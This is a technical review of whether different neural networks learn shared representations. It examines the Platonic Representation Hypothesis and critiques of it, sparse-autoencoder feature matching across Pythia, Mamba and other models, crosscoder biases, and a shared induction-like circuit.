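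Researchers use the word universality for several findings that need separate evidence. Two models may have similar overall geometry, meaning that inputs close together in one are also close together in the other. They may have matching individual features, or matching circuits, in which features interact in the same way. Geometry is the weakest evidence for natural features, because rotating a network's activations leaves every distance between inputs unchanged. Even if two models had identical geometry, we would have no reason to prefer "cat" and "car" as features over their sum and difference.

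### Similar geometry

The best-known claim about geometry is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text.

Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten nearest images and a language model to find the ten captions nearest to its own, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent of their neighbours. The actual overlap was higher, and it was greater for more capable language models.

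*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports two biases in this kind of evidence. The first comes from model width. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the main patterns of variation in two sets of activations, gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and the score grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. The widest models had 8,192 dimensions for only 1,024 inputs. The second bias comes from model depth. Researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

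To remove both biases, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recalculated the highest score over all pairs of layers. After many shuffles, they took the value c that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Negative results count as zero. A raw score of 0.40 thus becomes 0.14 if c is 0.30.

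Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that their global geometry converges. A correlation of 0.45 is still compatible with a weaker global trend.

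Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap in nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap within pairs of vision models or pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbours, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories, but not about which particular car is most like another.

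Short captions leave out much of what an image shows, which might explain the disagreement. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even with longer captions, agreement between vision and language models on the full ordering of distances was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement. Neighbour overlap does not depend on exact distances, whereas CKA does, so the two measures differ in more than whether they are local or global. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also does not depend on exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and counts the links that two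 models share. After calibration, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with the models' size.

They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two rescaled lengths, and a smaller τ makes the rule stricter. With τ = 0.1, a 10 percent difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39. At this setting, the neighbour score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the tree score to 35 percent. Any stricter rule lowers the scores, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened as τ decreased.

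This supports the view that models agree more on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are. The evidence that the agreement is global is less convincing. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the new measure partly repeats the local one. It also uses the same 1,024 images, so the objection about coarse neighbours still applies.

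### Shared dimensions in vision models

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, compared image networks more finely, one dimension at a time. They used linear regression to predict each of more than 200,000 principal components from the activations of other networks, and called the average accuracy on new images the component's universality. One set of networks differed only in their random seeds, another set of 19 in architecture, and a third set of nine in what they were trained to do.

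In every set, most components were specific to one network, with universality scores near 0, but a small group had scores near 1. These universal components appeared at all depths, and some grouped images by meaning, such as food or sports, rather than by simple properties such as edges.

Chen and Bonner also tried to predict the components from brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs. The universal components were by far the easiest to predict. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its overall similarity to the brain. Untrained networks shared some components too, because natural images have regularities that survive random filters, but those components resembled brain activity much less. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 162 vision models with 50 dimensions each. The shared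 dimensions were interpretable and predicted both activity in macaque visual cortex and people's judgments of which objects are similar.

The brain results are better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement between two language models, because a brain differs from an image classifier in its design and in how it learns. But a successful regression shows only that the other network or the brain contains the information, perhaps spread over many units. Chen and Bonner found the same trends when they matched dimensions one to one, but principal components can mix features.

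### Matching features in different architectures

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to compare the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Mamba carries a running summary of the text, called a state, from one token to the next instead of using attention. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models, then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent, in any layer, whose activity correlated with it most closely.

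The average best correlation was 0.681, whereas for random latents with the same sparsity it would be below 0.2, even after choosing the best match from so many. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.95. Matches also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent halfway through Pythia usually had its counterpart halfway through Mamba.

For comparison with the 0.681, two SAEs with different seeds on the same Pythia model averaged 0.806, and SAEs on two Pythia models with different seeds averaged 0.725. Changing the SAE's seed therefore lowers the average by 0.194 from a perfect 1, changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. Most of the disagreement between Pythia and Mamba seems to come from the SAEs. The 0.044 may be a slight underestimate, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which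 gives each latent twice as many possible partners.

Other architectures matched less well. The average was 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, and 0.49 from RWKV to Pythia. By a different measure, the two embedding models in the atomic-features study also shared only a small part of their largest dictionaries.

The best matches between Pythia and Mamba were mostly simple latents, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. This weakens the comparison because SAEs also find single-token latents in untrained networks, as described earlier. Two networks given the same text can both have a latent for an opening bracket without having learned anything in common. The random latents that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline don't rule this out, but a comparison between an untrained Pythia and an untrained Mamba would.

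The correlation may underestimate the agreement between complex latents, because two latents that respond to the same broad theme can correlate only modestly if they activate most strongly on different examples. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that was clearly specific to one architecture.

### The arrangement of matched features

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the directions of matched latents are arranged similarly in different models, for example whether "king" lies near "queen" in both. They paired latents with similar activity, then compared the two sets of directions using measures that ignore rotation.

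One such measure, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of the directions in each model that correlate with each other. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. As with images and captions, the models agreed less on a stricter measure that compares the distances between all pairs of latents. It gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings.

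Latents for related concepts often had similar arrangements across models too. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the similarity score was 0.83 for 24 latents about emotions and 0.72 for 32 about countries, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled pairs. But between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the score for countries was 0.39, which was not significantly above chance.

These scores describe only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded to punctuation or had no keyword in common among their most active tokens, and they allowed each latent only one partner. About 20 percent of the pairs usually remained. The filters didn't use the latents' directions, so they don't explain why the surviving latents are arranged similarly, but the other 80 percent might be arranged quite differently.

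The team also compared a trained Pythia-70M with a copy with random weights and found very little similarity, with only about 1 percent of pairs passing the filters. This suggests that the arrangement depends on training. However, the SAEs in this control were trained on far less text than those in the main experiments, and even when both models were trained, only 2 to 4 percent of pairs from such SAEs passed the filters.

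### Dictionaries trained on several models

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once instead of matching latents afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for vision models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) describe in *SharedSAE* how one randomly chosen model supplies the code for each batch of images, and every model's decoder has to rebuild its own activations from that code.

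Some latents were active for only one model. Those specific to DINOv2, which learns from images alone, included latents for depth, perspective and corners. SigLIP learns from images with captions, and its specific latents often responded to both a thing and its written form, such as one that was active on musical instruments and on printed notes. These differences fit what each model was trained to do, which suggests that training goals shape some features.

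However, a joint dictionary favours shared features. Suppose it covers three models and has room for one more latent. A feature that all three represent equally strongly reduces the total error three times as much as a feature found in only one, so the latent goes to the shared feature unless the other is three times as important to its own model. Joint training can also merge different features that occur together. If one model has a feature for snow and another has one for skis, a single latent may represent both on holiday photographs.

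Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the team first aligned stretches of text that ended at the same point. On average, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variation in a model's activations, compared with 83.1 percent for a separate SAE trained on that model. The activity of its latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the activity of latents from separate SAEs that were matched after training.

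That comparison overstates how much the models have in common, because training made all four models use the same active latents and rewarded each model's code for reconstructing the others. The latents' meanings are better evidence, since training didn't optimise them directly. Descriptions that fitted a latent in one model usually fitted it in the others, although only about 11 percent of the descriptions in the main test were clear enough to use. The latents' effects on the models' outputs were less consistent, with scores that had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

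The team then froze the shared latents' roles in the original models and attached new models, including a hybrid Qwen model with a different kind of attention in most of its layers. Each new model has its own encoder and decoder, so accurate reconstruction alone is weak evidence of shared features. Overlap in the tokens that activate each latent is more informative: for a typical latent, about 31 of the top 50 tokens in the hybrid model were also in the top 50 in the original models. The original models still influenced part of the training, so this match isn't fully independent either.

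### How comparisons can report false differences

Researchers also use a crosscoder, the shared dictionary introduced earlier, to look for differences between models. Each latent has one strength but a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction for model B has almost no length, researchers usually take the feature to be specific to model A.

The preference for sparsity can produce this result even when both models have the feature. Suppose a latent has strength 1 and the feature's true length in a model is s. If the penalty grows with the length of each direction, training chooses the length b that minimises

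(s − b)² + λb

The solution is b = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of length 1 in model A shrinks to 0.8, while the same feature with length 0.2 in model B shrinks to 0. The feature then looks absent from model B in the crosscoder, even though model B represents it at a fifth of its strength in model A.

Wang and colleagues point out another source of false differences. If two models respond to the same concept but respond most strongly to different examples of it, a crosscoder may learn a separate latent for each model, making one shared concept look like two unique features. Joint dictionaries can therefore make shared features look unique and unique features look shared, so both kinds of result need to be checked against the separate models.

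### Matching circuits

Wang and colleagues also compared a circuit. When a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, language models tend to predict "Potter". Transformers do this with two attention heads. At each position, the first stores information about the previous token, so the position of "Potter" also records that "Harry" came before it. The second, called an induction head, uses the new "Harry" to find that position and copies "Potter" from it.

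Mamba has no attention heads, so the team replaced parts of its state with values from a different text. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score of the correct token by at least 8 points, cutting its odds relative to an unaffected token about 3,000-fold. No other layer had an effect of much more than 2 points. Further replacements showed that a short-range filter combines the two tokens and writes the result into the state, from which the model later retrieves it.

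Both models thus store a token together with its predecessor and look it up when the predecessor appears again. The main difference is that Mamba stores this information one position later, on the token after "Potter", and the team doesn't know why.

This is good evidence that two architectures can learn the same algorithm, and it doesn't depend on matching SAE latents. But the comparison was qualitative and covered only one well-known circuit. There may also be few good ways to copy a repeated phrase, so the result is weak evidence about circuits for less constrained tasks. As with the dense and sparse transformers that solved logic problems, the broad steps were the same although the components differed.

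### What else could explain the agreement

Language models may share features only because their training is similar. Pythia and Mamba differ in architecture, but they learned from the same text, with the same tokens and the same task. Vision and language models match less closely in fine detail, which suggests that the kind of data matters, although images and captions also contain different information.

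The models also share a method, so an SAE may make the same mistake in both. A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short" could match almost perfectly across models, so a close match doesn't show that the latent is correct. The choice of SAE also affects the scores about as much as the architecture does. With TopK SAEs, the average correlation between Pythia and Mamba fell from 0.681 to 0.643, a drop of 0.038, compared with 0.044 for changing the architecture.

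Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that features that are easier to compute or learned earlier tend to account for more of the variation in a network's activations, even when the network has learned the other features just as well. This can make two networks look far more alike than they are. Suppose each has two independent features, and they share the easy one but not the hard one. If both features are equally strong, CKA is 0.5. If the easy feature is three times as strong as the hard one in both networks, CKA rises to 81/82, or about 0.99.

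The same bias affects SAEs, because representing strong features reduces the reconstruction error most, so these features are more likely to get a latent. This may be one reason the simplest latents matched best between Pythia and Mamba. The features that differ between models could be mostly weak ones that the SAEs missed.

### Testing whether a constraint increases agreement

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an inductive bias. To do that, researchers would have to decompose two different models with and without the bias, and check whether the models' features match better with it. Both cases would need the same number of latents, the same number active at a time and the same reconstruction error, and each would need its own estimate of chance agreement.

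Wang and colleagues' comparison between latents and neurons is a rough version of this. Neurons in Pythia and Mamba had an average best correlation of 0.291, against 0.078 by chance. If we apply Gröger and colleagues' rescaling to the averages, using the chance values as c, the neurons score 0.23 and the SAE latents 0.60. This is the best evidence here that sparsity brings out features that different models share. But the latents and neurons differed in much more than sparsity. The latents came from the residual stream and greatly outnumbered the neurons, and Mamba has no close counterpart to MLP neurons.

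Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the L1 penalty. The table gives the average best correlation.

| SAEs compared | Half the usual penalty | Usual penalty | Double the usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, different SAE seeds | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.833 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.766 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.720 |

Agreement between Pythia and Mamba rose by 0.047 as the sparsity penalty increased fourfold. Agreement between two SAEs on the same model rose by only 0.033, so more repeatable SAE training may not explain the whole increase between models. We would expect this if sparsity favoured natural features. However, a stronger penalty also changes how many latents are active and how accurately they reconstruct the activations, and it may remove rare, complex latents that seldom match. Average agreement would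 then rise even if no individual feature had become more natural.

A matched experiment could avoid this by following the same set of concepts, including rare ones, at every setting. It would be most informative for the constraints in later sections, such as nested dictionaries, sparse connections and blocks, because each was designed to fix a known error. For example, if nesting fills the holes in "starts with S", the repaired latents should match better across models than the originals. Removing them should also have the same effect in each model, which is worth testing because two models can share a mixture that neither uses.
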